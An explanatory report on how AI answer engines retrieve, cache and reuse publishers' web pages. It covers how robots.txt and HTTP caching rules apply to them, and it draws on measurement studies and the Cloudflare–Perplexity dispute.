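# Cached pages in AI answer engines, and whether storing and summarising them amounts to scraping

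## What answer engines do with web pages, and what counts as scraping

An answer engine retrieves web pages in response to a question and uses a language model (software trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) to write an answer from them, usually with links to the pages. Perplexity's main product works this way. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok do the same when they search the web, and search engines now put similar summaries above their ordinary results. Use is growing fast. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of ChatGPT in which information seeking rose from 14% to 24% of messages in a year. It also cites figures from the network company Cloudflare showing that page fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold on its network during 2025.

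Answer engines often keep the pages they fetch. They can then use a page fetched for one person to answer other people's questions, and the publisher sees no sign of it. Publishers tend to call this scraping, while the companies that run the engines prefer to call it reading on a user's behalf. Which description fits better depends partly on what the engine does with a page after fetching it, and partly on what "scraping" means.

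### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks an answer engine which heat pumps still warm a house at minus 25 degrees, and a consumer magazine has published its tests of a dozen models on its website.

The language model turns the question into one or more search queries. A search service returns a list of pages, typically with a title, an address and a short extract for each. In AWS's *Web Search*, a tool for developers from Amazon's cloud computing business, the model can also reword its query and search again if the first results are insufficient.

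Next, a program fetches the magazine's page from the origin (the publisher's own server) or takes a copy that the engine already holds. The page arrives as HTML, the code that a browser turns into what a reader sees, and the engine converts it to plain text. Text can be lost at this stage. Chen and colleagues planted codes in test pages and found that the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (which makes Grok) never passed on text that a page supplies only through JavaScript, small programs that many sites run in the reader's browser. If the magazine's table of results loads that way, the model does not receive the table.

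The engine may then cache the page, which means storing a copy so that it doesn't have to spend time fetching the original again. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, for instance, caches what it retrieves. Some companies store pieces of pages as well as whole pages. Perplexity splits documents into "fine-grained units" for its index, according to a company statement that The American Bazaar reported.

The remaining text goes into the model's input, next to the question. Anthropic estimates that an average 10 kB page comes to about 2,500 tokens, the fragments of text that models process and companies bill by. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and its purpose is to have the model base its answer on the retrieved text instead of on what it learned in training. RAG does not train or otherwise change the model, and unless somebody stored the page, none of it has to remain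 once the answer is finished.

Finally, the model writes the answer and the engine attaches links. In Amazon's version, each link includes the source's title and address and marks the part of the answer it supports. The user may click through to the source, or may already have everything they wanted from the answer.

### Browsers, crawlers and caches

Engineers wrote the web's working rules for programs older and simpler than answer engines. A browser requests a page because one person wants to read it, and displays it more or less as the publisher laid it out. A search crawler visits pages in bulk without anyone having asked about them, usually to index them, which means building a searchable store of what they contain and where they are. A shared cache sits between publishers and readers, keeps copies of recently requested pages, and gives the next reader the same page, which reduces the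 load on the publisher's server.

Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may request, though compliance is voluntary. They can also send a Cache-Control header with a page to specify whether, and for how long, anyone may store and reuse a copy.

Chen and colleagues model an answer engine as a program that fetches pages on demand for one user, as a browser does, rewrites them, and then answers other users from the stored copy, as a shared cache does. Both comparisons are loose, because the engine passes the page to software rather than showing it to a person, and gives later readers a new text rather than the publisher's page. They also point out that the robots.txt standard sets rules for crawlers but does not mention fetches that a user triggers, so each company has been able to decide whether the file applies to them.

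Sorting the bots by purpose does not fully resolve this either. *State of the Bots*, by TollBit, a firm that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, separates crawlers that gather training data, crawlers that build search indexes, and agents that fetch pages for RAG. But it lists PerplexityBot, Perplexity's declared crawler, as a hybrid of indexing and RAG.

### Live fetch, shared page cache and standing index

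Once the heat-pump question has its answer, the magazine's page can meet one of three fates.

In a **live fetch**, the engine requests the page because one user asked, uses it for that answer and discards it. Google's Gemini comes close to this, at least for pages that are new to Google. Chen and colleagues put pages containing several unguessable codes on their own servers, asked a service for one code and later for another, and checked the server log. If the service gave the second code correctly without a new request, it had kept the page itself, because its first reply did not contain that code. Gemini, which they accessed through Google's developer interface, requested the page again for every question, even when the same account asked minutes later. This shows that Google did not reuse the page, but a server log cannot show whether Google deleted it. According to Google's *URL context*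 documentation, the tool that retrieves pages for Gemini first checks an internal index cache and goes to the live web only if the page is missing there. The same documentation also lists as a limitation that the tool does not fetch live versions of pages, which seems to contradict both its own description of the process and the requests in the server log.

A **shared page cache** stores recently fetched pages so that the engine can also use them to answer other users' questions. Claude has one. In every completed trial, after one account had asked about a test page, a second account asked for a different code from that page and got the right answer without any request reaching the researchers' server. OpenAI's and xAI's services did the same. If fifty people ask about heat pumps within a few minutes of each other, the magazine's log may show only one visit.

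A **standing index** is a lasting, searchable store of pages or extracts that a company builds before anyone asks a question. AWS describes the one behind its Web Search as "a snapshot of web content hosted inside AWS". Search and page retrieval both use the snapshot, so a question sends no request to the publisher. If a page is not in the store, the user either is told so or gets an answer based on whatever else is available to the model. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* is a similar arrangement, in which ChatGPT answers questions from certain business, education and government customers using OpenAI's own indexed and cached content.

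A company may use more than one arrangement. In OpenAI's *Web search*, a tool for developers, one setting switches between "live", which lets the search reach the internet, and "cached", which limits it to saved content. Google's tool uses an index and a live fetch, one after the other.

### Five tests for a scraper

"Scraping" has no single legal definition. Its definitions all involve automatically extracting content from web pages for use elsewhere, but people add further conditions, often without noticing, and five such conditions are common.

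**Automated extraction** is the widest definition of scraping. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reports that the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, has suggested defining scraping as any automated collection of information from someone else's website. Every answer engine does this, whatever it does with the page afterwards. TollBit goes further and counts automated browsers, which can fill a shopping cart or book a table for a user, as a more interactive form of web scraping. But a forum post on the same OECD paper, *Paper on "data scraping" by OECD*, gives the definition as the extraction of AI training data. Taken literally, that would exclude answer engines, because RAG does not use the text for training. The post contrasts this with text and data mining, as defined in the European Union's copyright directive, which involves analysing material rather than taking it.

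The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) add a further condition for scraping, which is that the data is kept after the request. The Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued the guidelines in July 2026 as a draft for consultation. They describe web scraping as the use of automated tools for "extracting and storing" information, and in their account even the extraction step ends with the data in a storage location. The data is then cleaned, which includes removing duplicates and irrelevant HTML tags, and structured. The guidelines cover only the collection of data for training AI models. Apart from the training dataset at the end, though, the process is close to how a company fills a standing index, while a live fetch stops well short of it.

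Fetching a page for one person and using it only for that person resembles ordinary reading. An answer engine that keeps the page in a shared cache and reuses it for other people is more like a republisher, however quickly it deletes the copy. Conventional shared caches also serve other people, but hardly anyone calls them scrapers, presumably because they deliver the publisher's actual page. So reuse probably matters most to those who also object to the answer the engine gives in place of the page.

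**Replacement of the source** concerns whether the answer leaves the reader any reason to open the page. It depends little on storage. An engine could fetch the magazine's results live, delete them a second later, and still have given away the whole ranking, whereas a conventional search engine keeps an enormous index but sends readers on to the pages. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a suit against Perplexity, treats such a search engine as an intermediary whose clicks publishers rely on, which suggests that publishers do not find keeping copies intolerable in itself.

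One test for scraping is whether a crawler **disregards the site's rules**, so scraping depends on the site's consent. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* approves of crawlers that read robots.txt and stop when it forbids access. By this standard, one of two technically identical fetches can count as scraping and the other not, depending on what robots.txt permits.

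Set against the three arrangements, the tests come out like this:

| Test | Live fetch | Shared page cache | Standing index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated extraction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retention after the request | No | Yes, for a limited time | Yes |
| Reuse for other people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replacement of the source | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |
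| Disregard of the site's rules | Depends on the company and the site | Depends on the company and the site | Depends on the company and the site |

The arrangements differ only in how engines retain and reuse copies of pages. Deleting those copies does little to address complaints about lost readers or ignored refusals.

Amazon's Web Search terms apply these ideas to material that Amazon holds. Customers may not "extract, store, or reproduce content from Search Results in bulk" or use it to build a competing index. The clause covers extraction, retention and replacement without using the word "scraping".

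Publishers object that answer engines replace visits to their sites and keep copies of their pages. Encyclopædia Britannica, which sued together with its dictionary business Merriam-Webster, alleges that Perplexity "free rides" on its investment by copying articles and answering from them, which keeps away readers who would have brought in advertising and subscription money. The complaint cites Perplexity's August 2024 slogan, "Skip the links". It also quotes the company's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, who said in a 2023 interview that RAG requires, among other things, good logic for "rescraping".

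Answer-engine companies defend fetching web pages by saying they do it at a user's request. In a reply to Cloudflare, quoted in Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet*, Perplexity wrote that its agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific" and use it immediately. The reply contrasts a "helpful digital assistant" with a "malicious scraper". According to Fast Company Middle East, Perplexity also says that the fetched data does not go into a general database, and that a site willing to show a page to a person should show it to a bot acting for that person. This is a fair enough description of live fetching, but it doesn't cover everything Perplexity does, because the company also sells developers access to an index that it puts at "hundreds of billions" of web pages. An engine can use both an index and live fetching to answer the same question, and the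 defence applies only to the live fetching.

### Access, copies and output

In the United States, a site owner who objects to automated copying usually sues for copyright infringement, for violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (a federal anti-hacking statute), or for trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, in this case a server). None of these claims requires proof that the defendant is a scraper. Each concerns a specific act by the defendant, and for an answer engine those acts fall into three groups.

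*Access* concerns whether the engine had permission to request the page, and whether it bypassed a login or a block to reach it. *Copies* concerns the text that the company reproduces on its own machines, in a store or in the model's input, and whether a licence or a legal defence covers that copying. *Output* concerns how much of the publisher's wording the answer repeats, since copyright protects the wording but not the facts.

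An engine's access to a page, the copy it makes and the answer it gives can each be judged differently. If the magazine leaves its page open to everyone, an engine can fetch it with no access problem and then print the verdicts nearly word for word. Another engine might get past the magazine's paywall and report only that a certain heat pump cut out at minus 18. Its answer is probably harmless, but the way it got in is a problem, and the copy it made in the process may be one too.

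Encyclopædia Britannica's complaint also divides the process into stages. It uses the word "scrape", but its copyright claims cover copying when PerplexityBot collects pages ("curation"), copying when relevant articles go into the RAG model ("input"), and answers that reproduce or closely paraphrase them ("output"). A court could accept one of these claims and reject another. European data protection law also depends on what is done with the data. The EDPB's draft applies the General Data Protection Regulation to scraping wherever it involves processing personal data, for example by extracting, cleaning, structuring or storing it, so a company could not avoid the regulation by renaming its crawler an assistant. Deleting a page after a live fetch takes only the stored copy out of the dispute, because the fetch still involves a request to somebody's server, a copy in the model's input and an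 answer.

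## How answer engines fetch pages

An answer engine can get a page, such as a magazine's heat-pump tests, through its operator's own indexing crawler, through a program that fetches the page when a user asks a question, or through another business that already has the text or will fetch it. The publisher can block some of these routes more easily than others, and some leave no entry in its server log that names the answer engine.

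For each request, the log records the time, the network address it came from and the User-Agent, a line of text meant to identify the requesting program. Cloudflare warns in its documentation that any program can send any User-Agent, so the identification may be false.

### Three supply routes

An **indexing crawler** reads a site's robots.txt file and follows links from page to page to fill the standing index. It visits regularly under a declared name, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, from IP addresses that its operator publishes. These visits aren't tied to particular questions, so the site's owner can't tell from them how many answers used a page, if any. If a site admits both OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, which collects training data, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both search and training.

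A **user-triggered fetcher** requests a page while the user waits. OpenAI's fetcher is called ChatGPT-User, Anthropic's is Claude-User, and Perplexity's is Perplexity-User. Cloudflare found that ChatGPT-User made nearly three quarters of the requests from the five busiest bots of this kind on its network in July 2025.

The requests a website receives from an answer engine differ greatly by company. In tests that ran from September to November 2026, Chen and colleagues gave each service the address of a page and a question about it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers identified themselves by name, came from one or two cloud networks and typically sent one request per question. xAI's fetcher identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question, several at once. Its requests came from addresses on more than a thousand networks, and of 100 checked by hand, only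 38 came from hosting providers. One person's question to Grok could therefore look to the website like visits from six unrelated readers.

The services also handle errors differently. When the test server reported a temporary fault, OpenAI's fetcher sent three to eight requests, while Anthropic's stopped after one. When the server refused the page or reported it missing, xAI still sent four to 14 requests, though retrying was pointless. No service waited when the server's response called for a delay.

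An answer engine can also get pages from **search engines and scraping services**. If the text comes from a search engine, the publisher's server receives a visit only from the search company's crawler, possibly weeks before the answer engine uses the text. A publisher that wants to appear in search results will have allowed that crawler. A scraping service fetches pages on request. Some providers rent out cloud browsers, and TollBit writes that publishers cannot distinguish visits from these browsers from ordinary human traffic.

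Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their material comes this way. *AI Pulse*, from Akamai, a network company that sells bot protection, reports that evasive scrapers generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots, and that some AI vendors don't do all their own scraping. But the traffic figure covers scrapers working for any client, so it can't show what share ends up in answers.

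### The argument that a fetch is a visit

Web engineers use "user agent" for software that acts on a person's behalf, most commonly a browser. Browsers aren't expected to check robots.txt before opening a page. The companies that run fetchers argue that a program that requests one page to answer one person's question is doing the same job as a browser, and that robots.txt therefore doesn't apply to it.

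Perplexity makes this argument in *Agents or Bots?* (2025), its reply to Cloudflare. It adds that if every automated tool serving a user is suspect, so are email programs and browsers. It also warns of a two-tier internet, in which people's access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of their software.

The robots.txt standard, *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), gives this argument limited support. It addresses its rules to crawlers, which it describes as "automated clients", and separately mentions a browser as a client that displays a web page. Read literally, "automated clients" would include ChatGPT-User. However, its example is a search engine's crawler following links to build an index, and the problem it mentions is the inconvenience of crawlers visiting everything on a site. Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (2024) makes the same point about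 context, and notes that the standard does not define "crawler" the way a lawyer would expect a statute to. The standard also states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation, which matters for the legal force of robots.txt.

With the standard this loose, each company has written its own policy.

OpenAI tells sites to use robots.txt to control OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot. A site that bars OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except possibly as a navigational link. Changes to robots.txt can take about a day to register. For ChatGPT-User, robots.txt rules "may not apply", because a user initiates the request. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its commitment that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's new OAI-AdsBot is quietly crawling your landing pages*.

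Anthropic makes no such exception. It says all three of its bots (ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for users' questions) follow robots.txt and will not try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. It advises sites to refuse bots through robots.txt instead of blocking their IP addresses, since a blocked bot can't read the file. The policy does not cover the browsers Anthropic hosts for Claude to carry out tasks on websites.

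Google distinguishes crawlers, which discover pages by following links, from fetchers, which typically make a single request for a user. Its common crawlers, including Googlebot, always follow robots.txt when they crawl automatically. Its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules", according to Google's list of them. Perplexity cites this exemption as a precedent and claims it for its own assistant.

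OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to a new shared robots.txt signal that lets sites refuse the use of their pages for training. According to Search Engine World, Anthropic began recognising it on 30 October 2026, and OpenAI announced the same day that it would follow in the coming months. A magazine that uses the signal has refused to let its heat-pump tests be used for training, but has not said whether they can be used in answers.

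### Where the comparison weakens

A live fetch is fairly similar to a browser loading a page. Cloudflare found a clear daily cycle in ChatGPT-User's requests, matching the hours when people are active.

In the heat-pump example, however, the engine chose the magazine, not the user. That makes the fetch quite different from browsing. Fetches for Google's NotebookLM are closer to browsing, because users supply the addresses as sources. The user in the heat-pump example also does not see the page's advertisements and subscription offers. Chen and colleagues think robots.txt arguably applies to the fetch after all, because the page goes to software instead of a person.

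Keeping the copy weakens the argument more. If fifty people get answers from one fetch, the first person's request explains why the engine visited the page, but not why it kept the text to answer the other forty-nine. For those later requests, the fetch served the same purpose as an indexing crawl without being subject to an indexing crawler's rules. A magazine that bars every bot could have its page kept in a shared store because one person asked about heat pumps.

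The companies could respond that the concern in RFC 9309 is with crawlers visiting whole sites, and that when fifty users need the same page, a shared copy spares the server forty-nine visits. Conventional shared caches don't check robots.txt either. If the file exists to limit load, an engine that keeps pages serves that purpose better than one that discards them.

But many publishers now use robots.txt to refuse a particular use of their work. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that sites tightened their restrictions after generative AI arrived, apparently in response to training data collection. A publisher with that aim cares less about whether a crawler visits than about what happens to the text afterwards, which RFC 9309 does not cover. Its only provision on caching concerns the robots.txt file itself, which crawlers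 should not normally reuse for more than 24 hours.

An engine that wanted to share copies could claim the exemption from robots.txt for the first answer, but it would need another reason to ignore robots.txt when it stored the page.

### Cloudflare against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to reach sites that had blocked it. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity still had their content after they disallowed it in robots.txt and set firewall rules against both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

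To test this, Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could have found by following links. It barred all bots in robots.txt, added the firewall rules, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity described their contents in detail. Cloudflare reported that when its firewall blocked the declared bot, further requests arrived labelled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser, from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. It put the declared traffic at 20 to 25 million requests a day across its network and the undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million.

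Cloudflare then ran the test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read the robots.txt file and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the robots.txt rule and showed a block page instead, the fetcher stopped again, and no other visitor came in its place. OpenAI withdrew its commitment four months later, so the robots.txt result reflects a policy that no longer exists. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

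Perplexity replied that the 20 to 25 million requests came from users and were not scraping. It said the 3 to 6 million came from other customers of BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, and that Perplexity used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also complained that Cloudflare had obscured its methods and declined to answer questions about them.

If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare overstated the undeclared traffic by a factor of at least 65. That would be a serious mistake, but it would not explain the test results. Other BrowserBase customers had no reason to visit domains that nobody knew about, and Perplexity did not say how it was able to describe them. The visits could have been among the 45,000 that it acknowledges. The comparison with a browser is little help here, because it is an argument for ignoring robots.txt and these sites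 also had a firewall. Cloudflare sells bot blocking and had an interest in the result, so it would have been useful for someone independent to repeat the test.

Perplexity made two different claims about storage. It first said that its user-driven agents "do not store the information or train with it", which would mean they fetch every page live. A few lines later, it said that the content "isn't stored for training", which would still allow caching. Publishers can't tell from their logs which claim is accurate.

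### Tracing pages with canary tokens

Logs show which crawlers visited a site, but not which chatbots later used its text. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a way to link the two. They set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten details, called canary tokens, that changed from visitor to visitor. One crawler might read that an artist came from one town, and the next crawler that the artist came from another. If a chatbot later named the first town, its text had probably come through the first crawler.

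The researchers treated each combination of User-Agent and network as a separate visitor and counted 4,042 across the sites. After two months, in March and April 2026, they asked 22 chatbots about the invented people and companies. They accepted a link between a chatbot and a crawler only if at least two tokens matched. Each token came from a pool of at least 1,000 values, so they estimated the chance of two accidental matches at about one in a million.

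Four chatbots, including DeepSeek, returned nothing about the sites. The other 18 gave usable results, and the table shows some of the better-known ones.

| Chatbot | Visitor whose tokens it returned | Publicly known source? | Tokens still appeared with the site offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OAI-SearchBot | Yes | Yes |
| Claude | Bravebot (Brave's search engine) | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot | Bingbot | Yes | Yes |
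| Duck.ai | DuckAssistBot | Yes | No |
| Gemini | Googlebot | Yes | Yes |
| Grok | Googlebot | No | Yes |
| Grok | Visitors named as Chrome and Safari | No | Chrome only |
| Perplexity | PerplexityBot | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity | Googlebot | No | Yes |

Nine of the 18 chatbots returned text that a different company's search crawler had collected (the count is nine in the paper's table of results but ten in its text). The researchers checked that visits under Googlebot's name came from Google's network, so the chatbots had presumably taken the text from Google's search results. Reddit has sued Perplexity over this practice. Six chatbots returned tokens given to visitors with ordinary browser names.

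ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Perplexity-User do not appear in these results. Chen and colleagues did observe ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, but they had given the services exact addresses, while Seiden and colleagues gave only a name and a short description. This is probably because an engine fetches a page live when given its address, and otherwise often relies on an index. The researchers had also submitted their sites to Google, Bing and Brave, which may have skewed the results towards search engines.

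Promises about fetchers therefore protect publishers less than they appear to. Anthropic says that blocking Claude-User prevents its system from retrieving a site's content in response to a user's question. In the study, however, Claude's text came from Brave, and blocking Claude-User does not affect a copy that Brave already holds. To keep Claude from using that copy, a publisher might have to leave Brave's search results.

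The researchers then took ten of the sites offline and put a robots.txt file barring all bots on the other ten. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning text from both groups. Duck.ai stopped returning text from either group. Seiden and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that anyone disobeyed robots.txt, since the crawlers had collected the text before the file existed.

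The offline result is awkward for Perplexity, which had said in its reply to Cloudflare that when a question needs current information, the AI doesn't already have that information "sitting in a database somewhere". Two weeks after sites went offline, Perplexity was still answering with text that PerplexityBot and Googlebot had collected. The statement may have been true of Perplexity-User, but it was a poor description of the product.

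### How often bots obey robots.txt

Kim and colleagues made the largest controlled measurement, studying 36 websites at their university for 40 days in early 2025. They logged about 3.9 million requests and identified 130 bots that declared their names. On one busy site, they also tested three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each.

Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, following mild instructions more often than instructions not to open certain pages, which matter most to publishers. Crawlers working for search-optimisation firms complied best and search engines' crawlers were among the worst, with AI assistants and collectors of AI training data in between. AI search crawlers rarely requested the robots.txt file.

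That last finding is weaker evidence about answer engines than it seems, because Apple's crawler, Applebot, accounted for most of the AI search traffic in the logs, with about 118,000 visits. ChatGPT-User was among the 20 most active bots, but OAI-SearchBot and PerplexityBot were not. ChatGPT-User downloaded more data in about 3,000 visits than Googlebot did in 9,000.

An earlier, much smaller study described by Kim and colleagues had more favourable results. Seven AI bots visited its test site, and the six whose operators had promised to follow robots.txt did so. The seventh, Bytespider, ignored the file, but its operator, ByteDance, had made no such promise. The two studies are compatible if the large AI companies' stated policies are a fair guide to their bots' behaviour. The 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues, in which only Anthropic's fetcher requested the file, also suggest that they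 are.

Some of the violations may also come from other programs posing as these bots. Kim and colleagues found signs of this with bots that normally follow the rules, so a log can attribute violations to a company that didn't commit them.

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would make such borrowing much harder. A bot's operator attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, and the website checks it against a key the operator has published. A program without the operator's secret key can copy the name but can't produce the signature. According to Cloudflare, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites, was signing its requests in August 2025. TollBit (2026) reports that Google is experimenting with the system for its agent.

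Signatures would have shortened the argument over BrowserBase if each customer's requests had carried that customer's own signature. They only help with bots whose operators choose to sign, though a site could block all unsigned automated requests. They also identify only whoever makes the request, so the magazine could verify a signed visit from Bravebot and still not know that its heat-pump tests would be passed to Claude.

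## How long fetched pages are kept and who is answered from them

After an answer engine fetches a page, the publisher's server records nothing more until the engine fetches it again. To learn what happens in between, outsiders have to ask the engine questions and check whether it fetches a new copy. Chen and colleagues did this and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI share stored pages between customers and mostly ignore publishers' instructions on how long to keep them.

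### Six forms of copy

An engine that has fetched the magazine's heat-pump tests can keep them in several forms, and may keep more than one.

| Form | What the company holds | Can anyone recover the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw page | The HTML that the publisher's server sent | Yes, all of it |
| Extracted text | The words, without layout or scripts | Yes, except for anything lost in conversion |
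| Chunks | Separate passages from the page | Yes, and the whole article if every chunk remains |
| Embeddings | Lists of numbers representing the meaning of each chunk | Not by reading them, but the text usually sits beside them |
| Model-side cache | The model's intermediate calculations on a text | Not by reading it, but the model can quote from it |
| Saved answer | An answer written for an earlier user | Only the parts that the answer quoted |

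Anthropic's fetch tool returns a page's extracted text to developers with the time of retrieval, so they can read the text without opening the page.

According to Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2025) in *From Crawled to Published*, companies usually split each page into passages, convert each passage into an embedding (a list of numbers) and put the results in a searchable index. When a user asks a question, the engine converts it into an embedding too and retrieves the passages with the closest embeddings. One of their examples is Tavily, a search service for AI developers, which crawls a page once and uses its own cache for every later query.

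The language model takes text as input, so an engine that searches by embeddings still has to keep the passages somewhere. Whether someone could reconstruct the wording from the embeddings would matter only if a company kept them after deleting the text.

*Cache Mechanism for Agent RAG Systems* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a small store of passages for AI agents that specialise in a single field. In tests that included 6.4 million Wikipedia documents, the store took up 0.015% of the space of the full index and supplied up to 79.8% of the passages that the agents' queries called for. When the store is full, it drops the passages with the lowest priority, which is based on how well a passage has matched past queries, how central it is among the stored passages and how much space it takes. Priority doesn't depend on the passage's age or any expiry date set by the publisher, so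 a popular passage could stay long after the publisher had changed it.

A model-side cache saves computing time by storing the intermediate results a model produces as it processes every token of its input, before it writes anything. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the software can reuse those results. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) notes that this leaves the output unchanged. Some systems keep such results for whole retrieved documents. The model uses them whenever it quotes a page, so the page's wording is still available to it even though the stored results are not readable text.

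Saved answers contain the least of the publisher's wording and are the most prone to error. Shah changed the numbers in a set of documents and then repeated earlier questions. A simple cache, which reused any saved answer to a similar question, gave a wrong answer to 35% of queries on one dataset and 51.5% on another. Outdated facts do not explain all of these errors, because on the first dataset 15.5% of exact repeats got a wrong saved answer even when the documents had not changed.

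Shah's own system reuses an answer only if newly retrieved passages support it. This cut the wrong answers to 0% and 1.5%, but the system then reused saved answers for only 0.5% and 2% of the queries. It also compares the answer with passages in the company's own store, so it would miss a correction that had not yet reached the store.

### The rules for ordinary caches

HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange pages, has had rules for caches for decades. *HTTP Caching* (RFC 9111), by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, sets out the current rules. It distinguishes shared caches from private ones, which serve a single user and usually sit in a browser.

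A stored page is **fresh** while its age is below its freshness lifetime. Its age is the time since the origin generated the page or last confirmed it was still valid. The publisher can set the lifetime, in seconds, with **max-age** in the Cache-Control header, or with s-maxage, which applies only to shared caches and overrides max-age there. If the publisher gives no lifetime or expiry date, the cache may estimate a lifetime, typically as 10% of the time since the page last changed. If the magazine sends its page at 10:00 with max-age=600, a cache can give that copy to any number of readers until 10:10 without contacting the magazine.

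After 10:10 the copy is stale, and the cache normally has to **revalidate** it. The cache sends the magazine's server the date of its copy or an identifier for that version, called an ETag. If the page hasn't changed, the server sends a short "304 Not Modified" reply and the copy becomes fresh again. If it has changed, the server sends the new page.

Publishers can also be stricter:

- **no-store** forbids any cache to keep the page.
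- **private** allows a browser to keep the page but not a shared cache.
- **no-cache**, despite its name, allows storage but requires revalidation before every reuse.

The standard requires caches to obey these directives, but it is less clear whether an answer engine's store counts as a cache in this sense. According to the standard, its requirements do not necessarily cover what an application does with data after retrieving it, which is why a browser's Back button can show an expired page. An answer-engine company could argue that its store is application data of this kind, especially if the store holds extracted text instead of the page.

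That argument has two weaknesses. The standard recognises that some caches store the result of processing a page rather than the page itself, so converting HTML to text does not by itself take a store outside the rules. It also strongly encourages applications with hidden caches to define how they treat the directives, to avoid surprising authors. It gives the example of an application that reuses a no-store page for requests unrelated to the one that fetched it. An engine that reuses a no-store page to answer a different user comes close to this, though a company might reply that two questions about the same page are related.

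### How the researchers detected reuse

Chen and colleagues ran two web servers with identical content to test whether Cloudflare's network affected their results. One was behind Cloudflare, with its caching turned off, and the other was connected directly to the internet. The results differed only for two kinds of simulated fault.

As in the tests already described, the researchers asked a service for one of a page's hidden codes and later for another. In some tests, they changed the page or made it fail between the two questions. Their standard test page was only 2 KB long. Each address included a tag for the service being tested, so they could tell which service a request came from even when the fetcher identified itself as an ordinary browser.

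Most tests ran at least three times between 15 September and 10 November 2026, using the APIs that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell to developers. Google's page-reading tool failed too often on the test servers to run the full set of tests, so the result for Gemini is based on a few questions asked 5 and 15 minutes after the first one.

The researchers conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, because they saw neither company's fetcher request the file. The evidence is weaker for xAI because its requests look like a browser's and a request for robots.txt could not carry the tag used to identify them, so the researchers could have missed one. Both test sites also admitted every bot, so the study could not test whether any fetcher would disobey a refusal.

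Anthropic's fetcher had read the file within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, and it read it again after 60 to 70 minutes. A publisher who adds a refusal may therefore have to wait about an hour for it to take effect. The researchers did not test whether a new refusal also stops Anthropic from using a copy it already has.

### Who gets answers from the same copy

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused a page across different models and customers through their developer interfaces. They did so even when one customer had bought access directly and the other through a reseller, or when one was calling from Saudi Arabia and the other from the United States.

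The consumer apps varied more. The researchers tested eight apps, using two free accounts for each. They asked again from the first account after about 7 minutes and from the second after about 14.

| App | Reused for the same account? | Reused for another account? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes |
| Claude | Yes | Yes |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | Yes | Yes |
| Grok | In 1 of 3 runs | In 2 of 3 runs |
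| Gemini | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta AI | No | No |

Gemini's app behaved like a private cache, while its developer interface fetched the page again each time. Results from a company's developer interface therefore don't reliably show how its app behaves.

Sharing cached pages could also harm users if a page personalised for one customer reached another customer. The researchers tested this with links that contained a user's identifier, like those in marketing emails, and found no leak. OpenAI and xAI treated each personalised link as a separate page. Anthropic removed some common tracking tags before fetching, so everybody received the same general version. It treated links with other identifiers as separate pages. The test did not cover the apps or sites that recognise a visitor by cookies.

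### What the services do with Cache-Control

To test the header, Chen and colleagues served the same page under 19 settings and asked about each version again at intervals from 2.5 to 80 minutes. The settings included no-store, private, no-cache, several max-age values, and no instruction.

OpenAI used its stored copy for about 30 minutes under every setting and then fetched the page again, so it evidently runs its own timer. That timer is stricter than a one-hour limit requires, but it lets OpenAI reuse a page marked no-store for half an hour, which that setting forbids. xAI never fetched any of the pages again during the 80 minutes.

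Anthropic changed its behaviour partway through the study. On 7 and 15 October it reused pages under every cache setting, including no-store. In all six runs from 17 to 21 October it fetched no-store pages again for every question, but it still reused pages marked private or no-cache. The change shows that a company can follow at least part of the standard without new technology.

Anthropic's treatment of no-store was less consistent on other people's websites. The researchers asked repeatedly about a public page where NIST, the American standards institute, publishes a new random number every minute. NIST marks the page no-store, but in most rounds of questions Anthropic's tool supplied a copy dated 24 October, by then more than ten days old. The researchers could not explain why.

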